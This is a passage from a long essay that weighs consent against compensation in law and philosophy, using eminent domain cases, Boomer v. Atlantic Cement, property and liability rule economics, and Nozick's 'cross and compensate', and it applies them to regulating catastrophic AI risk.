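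The forecasts were wrong. The planned development never happened, and Pfizer later left the city. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the owners, puts the public money spent at more than $80 million. Kelo's pink house survives because it was small enough to move downtown. According to the magazine Reason, the city eventually approved nearly $6.5 million in tax breaks for a developer who planned 500 apartments on land that had stood vacant for more than two decades. The local newspaper also reports a new $40 million community centre on Kelo's old street, in The Day's *With Fort Trumbull development planned out, what happens to the RCDA?*

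It is also doubtful that the nine owners were blocking anything. Their lawyers, Bullock and Berliner (2025), note in *Arguing Kelo Then and Now* that the disputed lots made up only 1.54 of the 90 acres. The planners moved a road to spare the Italian Dramatic Club, a private social club popular with politicians, while condemning the houses around it. The development agent gave technical reasons for this, such as the level of the new street, but a city engineer testified that the planners could have saved either the club or the houses. Bullock and Berliner are not neutral, but the engineer's testimony supports them on this point. Since the planners could change the project to spare the club, they did not need every parcel, and the holdout problem is a weak justification for taking the rest.

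The decision caused an outcry. By Bullock and Berliner's count, 47 states tightened their rules through new laws or court rulings. Thirty narrowed the definition of public use, and 25 redefined "blight", a label cities had applied to neighbourhoods they wanted to clear. Eleven gave former owners a first chance to buy back land that the state had not used as promised. But some of the laws changed little. An older Reason post ranked Connecticut's own reform among the weakest in the country. Georgia's voters amended the state constitution in 2006, but an appeals court later upheld a private railway's taking of family land, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which was asking the state's supreme court to intervene.

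Takings for power lines have always been easier to justify than takings for hotels, because everyone uses electricity. A line that mainly supplies one data centre is harder to classify. Walayat (2026), in *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers*, reports that the supreme courts of South Dakota and Vermont approved takings for lines that gave state residents at least some power and a more reliable grid. In 1984 Mississippi's supreme court rejected a taking for a line that would have run into Louisiana without serving any Mississippi customers. Walayat expects courts to approve takings for lines that improve the local grid.

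Utilities therefore stress how many people a line will serve. "This is built for everybody," an executive at a Wisconsin transmission company says in E&E News' *Data center ‘extension cord’ draws landowners’ ire*. Entergy makes the same argument for its line, and other customers may well benefit. Under the company's application, those customers would also pay for at least $470 million of infrastructure, including this line, according to a 2025 report that WWNO cites.

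Because the regulator's approval goes far toward establishing a public purpose, landowners in Louisiana have started to challenge how it decides. Dustin McAnn, a cattle farmer, learned from a survey stake in front of his barn that Entergy wanted to run a different Meta line across his pasture, as he recounts in WWNO's *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines* (2026). He founded a landowners' group, which joined two others in suing the commission in November 2026 for adopting a fast-track procedure without proper public notice. Entergy wanted to use the procedure for seven more gas plants and their lines. In early December the groups asked a judge to stop a vote due on the 16th, according to WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026). They are trying to influence the commission's decision because an approved project would be much harder to resist in an expropriation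 court.

### What market value leaves out

American courts usually equate just compensation with fair market value, the price an informed buyer and an informed seller would agree on if neither were under pressure. This leaves out any extra value the property has to its owner. If Taney meant it when he asked for $12,000, paying him the $10,000 his neighbours accepted leaves him $2,000 short. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that eminent domain may pay such an owner far less than he would accept, and that this error is knowingly accepted when owners are paid what the land is worth "objectively".

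Leaving Taney's loss unpaid can also make a bad project look worthwhile. Suppose his parcel would be worth $11,000 to the town as part of a park. The town pays $10,000 and records a gain of $1,000, but Taney loses $2,000, so together they are $1,000 worse off. If the town had needed his consent, the sale would not have happened. If the parcel were worth $13,000 to the town, the park would be worth having, but Taney would still lose $2,000 while the town gained $3,000.

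Market value also excludes any rise in price that the project causes. In Guidacres, a town that paid every owner $8,000 would have kept the whole $2 million gain. With the cancellable contracts that Miceli and Segerson propose, each owner would have received nearly $2,000 of it. Eminent domain can therefore take away the ordinary share that a willing seller would have bargained for, as well as prevent one greedy owner from taking everyone's share.

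Some legal systems add a supplement. English law pays for moving and other disturbance, and gives people who have lived in their home for at least a year a further 10% of its market value, up to a cap. Louisiana's constitution entitles owners to compensation for the full extent of their loss. Georgia Power says its offers start at 125% of the appraisal. If Taney's land were his home, the English supplement would give him $11,000 in total, which is $1,000 too little, while Georgia Power's opening offer of $12,500 would satisfy him. The same offer would give an extra $2,500 to a neighbour who was happy to leave for $10,000. No percentage supplement can compensate someone who would not leave for any sum. Fortune (2026) put one such statement, "There's no amount of money for me", above its account of a planned line in eastern Pennsylvania.

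Owners do not reliably receive even market value when their property is taken. In *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (1976), Patricia Munch compared what Chicago paid for property it acquired for urban renewal in the 1960s with estimates of what the parcels would have sold for. She found that owners of expensive parcels tended to get more than market value and owners of cheap ones less. Her explanation involves the cost of going to court. A small percentage increase in the price of an expensive parcel may be enough to justify hiring a lawyer and an appraiser, but their fees can use up the whole gain on a cheap house.

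Yun-chien Chang's *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (2010) uses ordinary sales to estimate the value of condemned properties in New York City between 1990 and 2002. A little over half of the owners settled for less than the estimate and about 40% for more, and many payments were far above or below it. The sample covers settlements, so it cannot show whether owners who went to trial did better. Both studies also depend on a statistical estimate of market value, which will be wrong for some properties. Still, errors of this size are a bad sign for harder valuations, since houses in a big city are among the easiest things to price.

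Persistence can also raise the offer. Alabama Power offered the landowner in its case $80,000, then $132,000, and finally $194,000 over 16 months, though his land had presumably not changed that much. A court award may correct a low offer, but only for someone who can wait for it. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, students spent so much on influencing the price of a forced sale that the power to force one saved nothing overall.

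### A private company that could pay to pollute

A court can give a private company much the same power without calling it eminent domain. Calabresi and Melamed observe that someone whose nuisance is useful enough to escape an injunction has, in effect, a right to take property with compensation. New York's highest court granted such a right to the owner of a large cement plant near Albany in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970). Neighbouring landowners had complained of dirt, smoke and vibration, and the trial court agreed that the plant was a nuisance. New York precedent would normally have entitled the landowners to an injunction, even if stopping the plant cost far more than the harm it did.

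The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial court put the permanent damage to the neighbours' properties at $185,000. The appeal judges considered giving the company a deadline to control the dust, but doubted that one firm could quickly find a way when the whole industry had failed. They also expected that a deadline would pressure the company to settle on whatever terms the neighbours demanded. So they granted an injunction that would lapse once the company paid permanent damages. After that, neither the neighbours nor later buyers of their land could sue again over the same pollution.

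If the plant was worth everything the company had spent on it, an unconditional injunction would have let the neighbours ask for over 240 times their loss, much like the last owner in Guidacres. Awarding damages prevented that, but it also meant that a neighbour who simply wanted clean air could not insist on it. Once the company had paid, it had little reason to cut its dust further.

Judge Matthew Jasen objected in dissent that the ruling licensed a continuing wrong for a fee. In his view, the court had let a private company take its neighbours' property for its own profit, which a legislature could not have authorised without a public use. The majority could cite the jobs, but it had no development plan before it and no vote by an elected body. The payment covered only the landowners who had sued, not the other people who breathed the same air, and the majority left the wider problem of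 air pollution to government.

### When is an override defensible?

These cases suggest that a forced sale can count as protecting a right only if the holder survives to be paid. Kelo lost her land and her neighbourhood, but she was alive to argue over the price, collect it and move her house. A payment to heirs can replace some of what a dead owner would have received, but only if there are heirs.

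Someone must also be able to estimate what the holder loses. Appraisers can do this roughly for a strip of pasture because farmers often buy and sell pasture. They cannot observe Taney's attachment to his land, but sale prices give them a starting estimate, and his $2,000 shortfall is small beside the $10,000 he receives. Without any comparable sale, a court could not know whether it had left out a sixth of the value or nearly all of it.

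Compensation protects people only if the payer has the money. Louisiana addresses this by requiring Entergy to pay before it acquires the right, and Atlantic Cement owned a plant worth many times the damages. If a company takes first and then cannot pay, its victims are no better off than under rule three, which leaves the company free to harm them without paying.

The public purpose requirement matters because without it any rich buyer could evict anyone by paying them. *Kelo* shows that this requirement gives little protection when judges accept a forecast without testing it. Nine owners gave up their property for a development that was never built, and paying them market value could not have justified the taking.

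Finally, the holder needs a court that can hear the case, stop an unlawful taking and set a price that the taker does not control. The court needs to act before the loss becomes irreversible, as the Alabama judge did when he kept the company off the land. The owners in Lincoln Parish have such a court for the strip that Entergy wants, but no one has a similar proceeding for any danger from the AI systems that the electricity will run.

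## When do legal economists prefer compensation to consent?

Most legal economists prefer compensation when the people affected would find it hard to bargain. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, summarize the standard advice as that courts should use property rules when transaction costs are low and liability rules when they are high. Richard Posner gave this advice in the first edition of his textbook in 1972, but Krier and Schwab found about a dozen law articles from 1975 to 1986 that credited it to Calabresi and Melamed. Calabresi and Melamed were more cautious and warned that the problems with liability rules were just as real.

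The standard advice starts from the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, a right ends up with whoever values it most, whatever the law says. Suppose a factory gains 120 from polluting and its only neighbor suffers harm of 100. Under rule one, the factory needs her consent and buys it for something between 100 and 120. Under rule two, it pays damages of 100. Under rule three, it pollutes without paying, because she won't offer the 120 it would want for stopping. The factory pollutes in all three cases, and only the distribution of money differs. *Resolving Nuisance Disputes* (Polinsky 1980) also finds injunctions and damages equivalent under ideal conditions. In those conditions, a judge might as well grant the injunction, since it doesn't require her to calculate the harm.

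With a thousand residents, the factory would probably never collect all the permissions. An injunction would then keep it shut and waste a gain of 20, while damages of 100 would let it open. But this assumes that the court knows the harm is 100. In later editions Posner added a footnote conceding that there is an argument for an injunction if courts cannot compute damages with reasonable accuracy. The advice therefore conflicts when a danger affects many people and nobody can put a value on it, because large numbers favour a liability rule and harm that is hard to value favours a property rule.

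### Damages set at the average harm

Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, argue that a court does not need to know the harm in each case. They find that liability rules do better than property rules for some important kinds of harm to others, even when courts have only limited information.

Suppose the factory still gains 120, but the harm to the residents is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 200. The court knows only the average harm, 100, and nobody can bargain. An injunction keeps the factory shut, so society gains nothing. If the court sets damages at 100, the factory pays and pollutes, for an average gain of 20. A court that knew the exact harm could stop the factory whenever the harm was above 120, which would raise the average gain to 36. The difference of 16 comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which the factory pollutes under damages although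 the harm exceeds its benefit.

So far, damages have done better than the injunction but only as well as free pollution, which also yields 20. Damages do better than free pollution when factories differ in ways the court cannot see. Suppose half of the factories gain 120 from polluting and the other half gain only 80.

| Rule | Factory that gains 120 | Factory that gains 80 | Average gain to society |
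|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stops: 0 | Stops: 0 | 0 |
| Free pollution | Pollutes: +20 | Pollutes: −20 | 0 |
| Damages of 100 | Pollutes and pays: +20 | Stops: 0 | 10 |

The same result holds in general. Let B be a factory's benefit, which only the factory knows, let H be the average harm, and let E stand for the average over all factories. An injunction yields 0, free pollution yields E[B] − H, and damages yield

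E[max(B − H, 0)].

This is at least as much as the other two rules yield, and more whenever some factories gain more than H and others gain less. The court has to estimate only the harm, because each factory already knows its own benefit and compares it with the price. Sherwin, in *The Truth About Property Rules*, identifies this use of private information as the main advantage Kaplow and Shavell claim for liability rules.

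The derivation assumes that a factory's benefit is unrelated to the harm it does. If factories that gain more also do more harm, damages can be the worst of the three rules. Suppose the factories that gain 120 do average harm of 150, and those that gain 80 do average harm of 50, so that average harm is still 100 overall. If the court charges every polluter 100, the more harmful factories pollute at a loss to society of 30 each, while the cleaner ones shut down and forgo a gain of 30. Society loses 15 per factory on average, whereas it would break even under an injunction or with free pollution. A court could avoid this by charging each type of factory for its own average harm, if it could tell the types apart. This exception matters for AI because the most capable models are plausibly both the most profitable and the most dangerous.

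Kaplow and Shavell make their own exceptions. Sherwin reports that they think neither kind of rule is better in general when bargaining is costly but possible. They also expect property rules to work better when someone wants to take a physical thing. If anybody could take your car for its average price, and it was worth more than that to you, you would have to pay one would-be taker after another to leave it alone.

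### Harms without a usable average

Some harms have no finite average that a court could set as damages. Suppose the harm is 4 with a probability of one half, 16 with a probability of one quarter, 64 with a probability of one eighth, and so on, quadrupling each time the probability halves. In seven cases out of eight, the harm is 64 or less, well below the factory's benefit of 120. To find the average, we multiply each harm by its probability and add up the results, but these are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on, so the sum grows without limit. If a court stopped after five terms, it would set damages at 62 and the factory would pollute, but including the sixth would raise damages to 126 and the factory would stop.

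Actual harm has a ceiling, since a disaster can't kill more people than there are. But the ceiling doesn't help much in a series like this one, because the worst possible outcome alone accounts for about half of the average. The court would have to know how bad and how likely that outcome is, but it could not learn either from ordinary cases, and no court would exist after an extinction to correct the estimate.

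Damages that are correct on average also do little to deter an injurer who cannot pay them. A factory that gains 80 from polluting should stop if the pollution does 100 in damage. But if a court can collect only 60, the factory will pollute, keeping 20 while society suffers a net loss of 20. Rare disasters widen the gap between the average harm and the average payment. Suppose a venture earns 120 but has a 1% chance of doing 1,000,000 in harm, so the average harm is 10,000. If its owner can pay at most 5,000, and only after a disaster, his average payment is 50 and he goes ahead. Shavell's own treatment of accident liability includes this judgment-proof problem.

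### How wrong can a court be?

Krier and Schwab question whether courts can find even the average harm. Kaplow and Shavell, in an early version of their argument, supposed that harm was equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500, and had the court award the average, $1,000. Krier and Schwab ask how the judge learned that there were three possible levels of harm, let alone how likely each was.

Some legal scholars object that the standard advice, to use liability rules when bargaining is difficult, assumes that courts can easily measure harm. They call the cost of measuring it an assessment cost. In their example, which follows Polinsky, a factory does $120,000 of harm that it could prevent for $100,000, but the judge puts the harm at $90,000. The factory pays the $90,000 and keeps polluting because that is cheaper than stopping, and $20,000 is wasted because the harm exceeds the cost of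 preventing it. On this view, high bargaining costs favour liability rules only when assessment costs are low.

| | The court values harm badly | The court values harm well |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining fails** | Neither rule works | Liability rule is better |
| **Bargaining succeeds** | Both rules work | Both rules work |

Krier and Schwab suspect that in many real disputes bargaining and valuation are both hard, because the same things make them hard. A company that wants permission from a thousand people has to learn what each of them would accept. A judge setting their damages needs the same information, and those people have as much reason to exaggerate to her as to the company.

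Kaplow and Shavell reply that even in this case a liability rule makes the company compare its benefit with some estimate of the harm, while an injunction involves no comparison. The formula above shows that if a court sets damages too low, some factories will pollute when they should stop, but the result is never worse than if all polluted freely. If it sets damages too high, the result is never worse than under an injunction. But a mistaken court can still do worse than the better of these two property rules. Suppose three-quarters of the factories gain 80, the rest gain 120, and the average harm is again 100. If the court charges 70, every factory pollutes and society loses 10 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing under an injunction.

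Much therefore depends on whether courts err in one direction. In property cases they probably do. Posner observes that people who value their property at less than the market price tend to sell it, so few owners gain enough from market-value awards to balance those who lose. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that experts could compile tables of the losses that courts leave out. Krier and Schwab are skeptical of using a table to value a life or a view, although a rough table would presumably be better than counting those losses as zero.

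Krier and Schwab have another, more speculative worry. If courts award damages whenever bargaining looks difficult, people have less reason to find ways of making it easier. Their example is a landowner who has a right of way across her neighbour's property and wants to use it to reach a second plot. If she builds before asking, the neighbour can demand almost anything. She could negotiate before building, but she has little reason to if courts usually let people in her position pay modest damages. An AI company that expected to pay for its risks later would likewise have little reason to help create a way to ask the public first.

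### Why the law usually insists on consent

Smith (2004), in *Property and Property Rules*, begins by noting that most scholars in the field had come to think liability rules generally better, yet the law treated them as the exception. He cites a 1997 Wisconsin case in which a company wanted to move a trailer home across a couple's land. The couple turned down every offer, partly because they wrongly believed they might lose some of their rights if they agreed. The company crossed anyway and did no significant damage. The court upheld punitive damages of $100,000.

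In *Un vistazo mas claro de "La Catedral"*, the Spanish translation of a 1997 article, Epstein argues that the law should generally require an owner's consent. A buyer refused by one owner can usually go to another, so the power to take without asking saves little. It would also require a public official to set the price of every forced sale, and that price would often be too low. Epstein asks whether someone should be free to take another person's wedding ring by paying its market value, and expects readers to say no.

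Epstein makes an exception to requiring consent for emergencies and for cases in which two parties can deal only with each other. If the owner values a thing at 10 and the other party values it at 1,000, almost any price in between would suit both, but they may waste much of the possible gain of 990 fighting over it. The law may then allow a forced sale under supervision. Epstein wants courts to minimize the combined losses from owners exploiting their power to refuse and from takers paying too little. He thinks underpayment is the greater danger in routine cases. He admits that nobody can prove this factual claim precisely, and relies on legal systems everywhere seeming to agree.

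The agreement among legal systems is good evidence about rings and houses, which have substitutes. It is weaker evidence about a danger to the whole world, because a company can't turn to someone else when a person refuses. By Epstein's test, this case looks like one of the exceptions where compensation is preferable to consent. But the problem of underpayment is also most severe here, since any price a court set might be too low by an enormous amount.

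Smith himself attributes the dominance of property rules to the cost of information. He relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. An asset with a 75% chance of being worth $100 and a 25% chance of being worth $40 is risky, but we can calculate its expected value as $85. If we don't know the values, the probabilities or even what might happen, we face uncertainty and can't calculate an expected value. Setting damages at the average harm requires officials to sort cases into classes with known averages, as an insurer does with house fires. Smith thinks they often cannot do this at a reasonable cost.

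He argues that owners often deal with uncertainty better than courts do. A woman might buy a field because she thinks its odd rock formation will attract tourists in twenty years. If anyone may take the field at today's price, she must either convince a judge that the tourists will come or pay the taker to leave. The judge has reason to doubt her, since every owner has an incentive to exaggerate what her land is worth. Under a property rule, she keeps the field and waits to find out whether she was right. Owners who value their property unusually highly also don't have to spend money on fences, alarms and secrecy to keep out people who would underpay them.

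Only part of this applies to AI risk. The point about averages does, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the average harm of building a system more capable than any before it. But a property rule is easy to apply to a field partly because the field has a boundary, and everyone understands what it means to stay outside it. A right not to be exposed to danger has no such boundary, since nobody has settled how large a risk violates it. The people exposed also differ from the woman with the field. They know better than a court what their lives are worth to them, but the company may know more than they do about how dangerous its system is.

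### Do people bargain once a court has decided?

Ian Ayres and Eric Talley, as Sherwin summarizes them, argue that liability rules can help even when people are able to negotiate. Under a property rule, a resident who hopes to sell a factory permission to pollute has reason to exaggerate her harm. Under a liability rule, the factory may pollute if it pays fixed damages of, say, 100. If her harm is really 40 and the factory would gain only 80 from polluting, it won't pay 100, so she has a reason to admit that she would take less. If her harm is 150 and the factory would gain 120, she would rather pay it up to 50 not to pollute. A resident who exaggerates therefore risks losing a sale or inviting a demand for a larger payment, which gives her more reason to be candid.

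Kaplow and Shavell disputed this argument in a reply published the same year. Either way, the argument concerns negotiations between a few people and is little help to a company that would have to negotiate with billions.

It also assumes that people treat their legal rights as things to trade. Ward Farnsworth tested this in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)* by looking at twenty nuisance disputes that had gone to judgment. He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained after the court decided, and whether they would have if the other side had won. The parties had not bargained in any of the cases, and none of the lawyers thought a different result would have led them to. The lawyers said that the parties disliked each other too much, or did not regard their rights as something to sell.

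Twenty cases is a small sample, and half of the lawyers' answers were guesses about something that never happened. People who fight a lawsuit to the end are probably angrier or more stubborn than those who settle. Each court may even have happened to give the right to the side that valued it more, leaving nothing to bargain over. Farnsworth acknowledges all of this, and allows that companies with large sums at stake may behave differently. Still, an injunction in a case like these usually settles the matter and is unlikely to start a negotiation.

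In *The Economics of Enmity* (2002), Farnsworth quotes Eric Posner's view that damages are the better remedy when a nuisance has caused anger and hard feelings, since the parties won't correct an inefficient injunction. But a neighbour who would not sell her clean air to a man she despises may well be a sincere refuser, and damages would override her refusal.

The right to refuse can affect the price a person would accept. In another of Farnsworth's examples, an airline offers passengers $200 to take a flight two hours later, and few accept. If the airline instead told them to pay $200 or move to the later flight, many would probably move. Passengers seem to value the two hours at more than $200 when they already have the seat, and at less when they must pay to keep it. Experiments with mugs and chocolate bars have found the same pattern. A court estimating the average harm from a risk must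 therefore choose between what people would pay to avoid it and what they would demand to bear it. The second measure treats them as already entitled to safety, and it will usually be larger.

Judges do not seem to think about their work in these terms. Farnsworth informally surveyed 70 of them in his part of the United States. Three could state the Coase theorem accurately, and none believed it had ever influenced a decision.

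### When people disagree about the danger

*Entrepreneurship and the Internalization of Externalities* (1981), by the economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith, considers the choice between the two kinds of rule for new ventures whose danger is disputed. A consent requirement lets the most pessimistic person decide whether such a venture goes ahead. If the entrepreneur instead has to pay for any harm later, he can act on his own more hopeful estimate.

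Suppose a company expects to earn $120,000 from a venture. If it goes wrong, each of 100 neighbours will lose $100,000. The company puts the chance of that at 0.5%, which makes the total expected harm $50,000. Ninety-nine neighbours agree with the estimate and honestly ask for $500 each, or $49,500 in total. The hundredth thinks the chance is 90% and just as honestly asks for $90,000. The company would have to pay $139,500 for everyone's consent, so it abandons the venture.

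Under a liability rule, the company expects to pay $50,000 in damages and goes ahead. The pessimist still thinks she will probably lose $100,000, but also that she will probably receive $100,000 in compensation. If the compensation would fully make up for the loss, she has no reason to mind who is right about the odds. The company does have a reason, because if the true chance is 2%, its expected damages are $200,000 and its optimism will cost it $80,000 on average. A company that makes this mistake often enough will run out of money.

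Probably the most attractive argument for liability rules is that they don't require a court to settle a scientific dispute in advance. The court only has to measure harm that has already happened. This suits new technology particularly well, since nobody can show beforehand whose estimate of the harm is better.

A liability rule works only if someone survives to collect damages. If the harm in the example were the death of everyone, including the judge, the company's expected damages would be zero, whether it put the chance of disaster at 0.5% or 50%. If the pessimist turned out to be right, the optimist would pay him nothing, though the optimist would die too. Without those payments, the rule would let the optimist decide for everyone.

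Competition makes a liability rule riskier. If ten companies could each attempt the same venture, and all of them estimated the danger honestly but imperfectly, the first to go ahead would tend to be the one with the lowest estimate. The threat of damages would normally discourage that company from relying too heavily on its own judgement, but it could not do so if the harm were extinction. A property rule would then let the most pessimistic person in the world block the venture, while a liability rule would let the most optimistic developer go ahead with it.

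### Eight billion people and no price

A danger from AI that affects everyone belongs in the cell of Krier and Schwab's table where neither rule works. No company could bargain with everyone, which favours a liability rule. But a court would have no past cases from which to calculate an average loss, and the worst outcomes could make up most of any average it tried to calculate. These valuation problems favour a property rule.

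Kaplow and Shavell's reply is partly persuasive for a survivable disaster. A company that expected to pay billions would at least have to consider the harm, and even damages set far too low would be no worse than letting it impose the risk for free. But nobody could collect damages after extinction, so the company would have no real liability to weigh against its profits. An injunction, by contrast, could restrict the company too much. The company could never buy its way out, so the project would be forbidden even if its benefits turned out to be large and the danger small.

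In most of this literature, it matters little if a court gives an entitlement to the wrong side, because the parties can trade it or the other side can take it by paying a price. With catastrophic AI risk, the entitlement would stay where the law first put it. Krier and Schwab say that judges should make that first choice on grounds of efficiency and justice, using "justice" to mean everything that matters besides efficiency, and they concede that making trade-offs between the two seems close to impossible.

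## Does compensation make it permissible to put someone at risk without asking?

People harmed by a project may have a complaint even if the project creates more value than it destroys and its developer could pay for the damage out of the profits. If a surgeon breaks my arm to practise setting it, and pays me generously, we may both end up better off, but I would still say that he should have asked. Much of the philosophical argument about paying instead of asking goes back to chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

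Nozick, a libertarian, thought of a person's rights over her body and property as a boundary that others may not cross, even to do more good elsewhere. He left open whether they may cross it to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". He asks why we should not permit every crossing if the person who crosses pays full compensation, and why we should not forbid every crossing that the owner has not agreed to beforehand. In legal terms, the first policy would protect everything by a liability rule, and the second would protect everything by a property rule. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls the first policy "cross and compensate" and argues that Nozick accepted more of it than most readers have noticed.

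Full compensation here means a payment that leaves the person, by her own judgment, no worse off than if nobody had crossed her boundary. By this standard, Taney would get his full $12,000 instead of the market price.

### Why not let people cross and pay?

One objection is that compensation can divide the gains unfairly. If the factory gains 120 and pays its neighbour exactly 100 for her harm, it keeps the whole surplus of 20, which it would probably have had to share if it had needed her agreement. Nozick thinks it unfair that the person who crosses another's boundary should always keep the surplus. Sobel agrees but thinks this is easy to correct, since the rule could require the factory to pay 110. The neighbour would then get half the surplus, but the factory still wouldn't need her consent.

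Nozick's longest argument is about fear. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, anyone may break anyone else's arm if he pays compensation. Only one person a year does it, and his victim receives enough to cover the pain, the lost wages and her months of worry. The other 999 people also worried but receive nothing. It would be hard to make the man who broke the arm compensate them, because they were afraid of everyone who might have used the same permission. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing such acts. He expects people to be afraid even when they know they will be compensated, because they can fear an injury without first judging whether it would leave them worse off overall.

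Sobel answers that libertarians cannot treat reasonable fear as enough to show that someone has crossed a boundary. In a libertarian society, people also have reason to fear falling down a well and being left there by passing strangers, since nobody may force the strangers to help. If reasonable fear were enough, the strangers would have crossed a boundary by walking past. This is a good reply to Nozick in particular. A reader who thinks that strangers do have an enforceable duty to rescue can accept the point about the well and still treat widespread fear as a harm that somebody must answer for.

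Some harms, most clearly death, cannot be compensated at all. Sobel points out that cross and compensate needs no special exception for these harms, because if permission depends on full compensation, acts that cause them are not permitted. On this reading, the policy does not allow even a very rich person to kill someone.

Nozick adds that a system that allows boundary crossings if compensation is paid uses people as means and leaves their plans open to arbitrary interference. Sobel observes that Nozick mentions this as a drawback but doesn't use it to set a limit on such crossings.

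### Why not insist on consent every time?

Nozick allows some compensated boundary crossings without prior consent because they bring great benefits and negotiating over them beforehand would cost too much. This is close to Calabresi and Melamed's argument about motorists, and Sobel finds it out of place in a theory of rights. If a compensated crossing infringes someone's right, the expense of finding them should not excuse it, and if it doesn't, their being easy to find should not make it wrong.

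Nozick requires those who benefit to pay compensation, whereas a cost-benefit test requires only that they gain enough to be able to pay it. In his airport example, noisier flights should continue only if passengers gain more than the neighbours lose, and the passengers must then pay the neighbours.

A general requirement to get consent for risk is unworkable because, as Hansson points out, nearly everything people do endangers somebody slightly. Nozick rejects a ban on imposing risk without consent because it would not suit a society with "a presumption in favor of liberty". But compensation is difficult too. A man who burns your fence knows whom to pay, while a motorist who wants to pay a tiny sum to everyone he endangers will never identify most of them. He could instead pay only the person he hits, but if she dies, he cannot fully compensate her. Nozick suggests that people might sell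 in advance the right to collect for their own deaths, so that they could spend the money while alive. The buyer would have to outlive the seller to collect, so the scheme could not work for extinction.

He also mentions Charles Fried's idea that we might each allow others to impose trivial risks on us in return for the freedom to do the same. Peter Railton objected that people impose very unequal risks on one another. The objection is stronger for AI than for traffic, since an AI company may endanger everyone, including a cattle farmer who endangers almost nobody.

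Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, thinks the problem begins when Nozick treats each risky act as an isolated event between two people. In ordinary life everyone both creates and bears risks, often from many sources at once. Rabinowitz would therefore judge the public rules about who may impose which risks together, as a set. No private person has the authority to issue and enforce such rules, so people also need a procedure, perhaps a democratic one, for choosing who does. This seems to describe how societies handle traffic and smoke better than Nozick's approach does. But it leaves an outvoted person exposed to risks she opposed, and Rabinowitz's introduction gives her no separate right to refuse them.

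Under Nozick's principle of compensation, a society that forbids a risky activity may owe something to the person it stops. Someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive gives up a normal part of life for other people's safety, so those people should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. The principle resembles the Arizona judgment that closed a feedlot at a developer's expense, but it covers only disadvantages relative to a normal life. A company forbidden to build a dangerous AI system would presumably have a weak claim, since most people get by without building one.

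### A man who wants no money

Sobel's most damaging example is a fictional version of the billionaire Howard Hughes. He is very rich, has little interest in the products of industry and is extremely fussy about contaminants. A factory's smoke would hardly affect his health, but he sincerely would not be content to breathe it for any payment. Since each person judges whether a payment leaves her as well off as before, nobody can compensate Hughes, and the factory must close. Nozick turned to compensation partly to avoid giving each individual a veto, but Hughes would still have one.

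A court could solve this by deciding what the smoke is worth. The factory could then run, and Hughes would receive some money but still have a grievance. Sobel notes that Nozick could hardly welcome this solution, because he wanted to stop other people from deciding what is good for us. Anyone who designs a liability rule must likewise either let right-holders set the price, which gives a veto to everyone who sincerely refuses, or leave some right-holders underpaid.

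Suppose I tell you not to touch my property at any price, but you can reasonably foresee that I won't mind once you have paid me. If you may go ahead, my explicit refusal counts for very little. Nozick himself describes the right to decide what happens to a thing as central to owning it. Sobel argues that cross and compensate therefore makes other people part-owners of my body. Nozick made the same complaint about redistributing wealth to achieve a fairer pattern.

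Sobel thinks these problems arise because libertarians protect every boundary so strongly, however small the harm from crossing it. He imagines a pollutant whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If releasing it without payment were as hard to justify as taking someone's kidney, most industry and transport would have to stop. Sobel suggests that a more serious infringement should require a greater good to justify it. This is plausible, but it gives up the simplicity that drew many people to the theory.

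### The cabin and the dock

Some philosophers think that something more important can justify overriding a right, but that whoever overrides it may still owe the right-holder something. They distinguish between infringing a right and violating it. To infringe a right is to do what it protects someone against, and to violate it is to do so without justification.

In the standard example, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard shelters in a stranger's mountain cabin, burns the furniture to keep warm and eats the food. *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* (Coleman and Kraus, 1986) contrasts him with a vandal who wrecks the cabin for no reason. Neither has the owner's permission, and Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson think both must pay. The hiker has done nothing wrong, so wrongdoing cannot explain why he owes compensation. One natural explanation is that he infringed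 the owner's right.

*Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910) is the usual legal counterpart. During a violent storm, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock in Minnesota, and the waves threw the ship against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The state's supreme court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay. Coleman and Kraus find it plausible to read the payment as a condition of using the dock legitimately. They read a New York case the same way. In that case, a company had to pay for damage its blasting did to a garage, even though it had not been negligent. The blasting case is closer to most technological risk because the company was doing its ordinary business, not responding to an emergency.

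These cases probably do not justify imposing a risk of death. The hiker's life was at stake, and the cabin owner lost only furniture and food. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) gives a similar example. You are away on holiday, and I suddenly need a little of your medicine to survive. I may take it, but not if you need it to save your own life. Offering you money would not seem to change that.

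Exposing someone to a small risk of death is different from exposing them to certain death, and McCarthy allows that someone may speed to get a critically injured person to hospital, although speeding endangers others. So a justification like the hiker's can extend to risking lives. The duty to pay is harder to apply in such cases, because the driver cannot restore a pedestrian he has killed the way the hiker can replace a chair.

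The hiker was also unable to ask, and would have died if he had waited. A company that plans a dangerous product for years could ask at least some of the people it will endanger. Aaronson hopes that AI might protect humanity against other threats, and those threats are the closest parallel to the hiker's blizzard. To justify not asking, a developer would have to show that they leave no time to ask.

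### Can a right for sale still be a right to choose?

Coleman and Kraus begin with the puzzle of how a liability rule can protect my right by letting someone else take what I have at a price set by a third person. Classical liberals think a right gives me control over an area of life. On that view, a liability rule protects the value of my property but not my right to it. Some economists assume that a right only guarantees me a certain level of welfare, in which case full payment gives me everything I had a right to.

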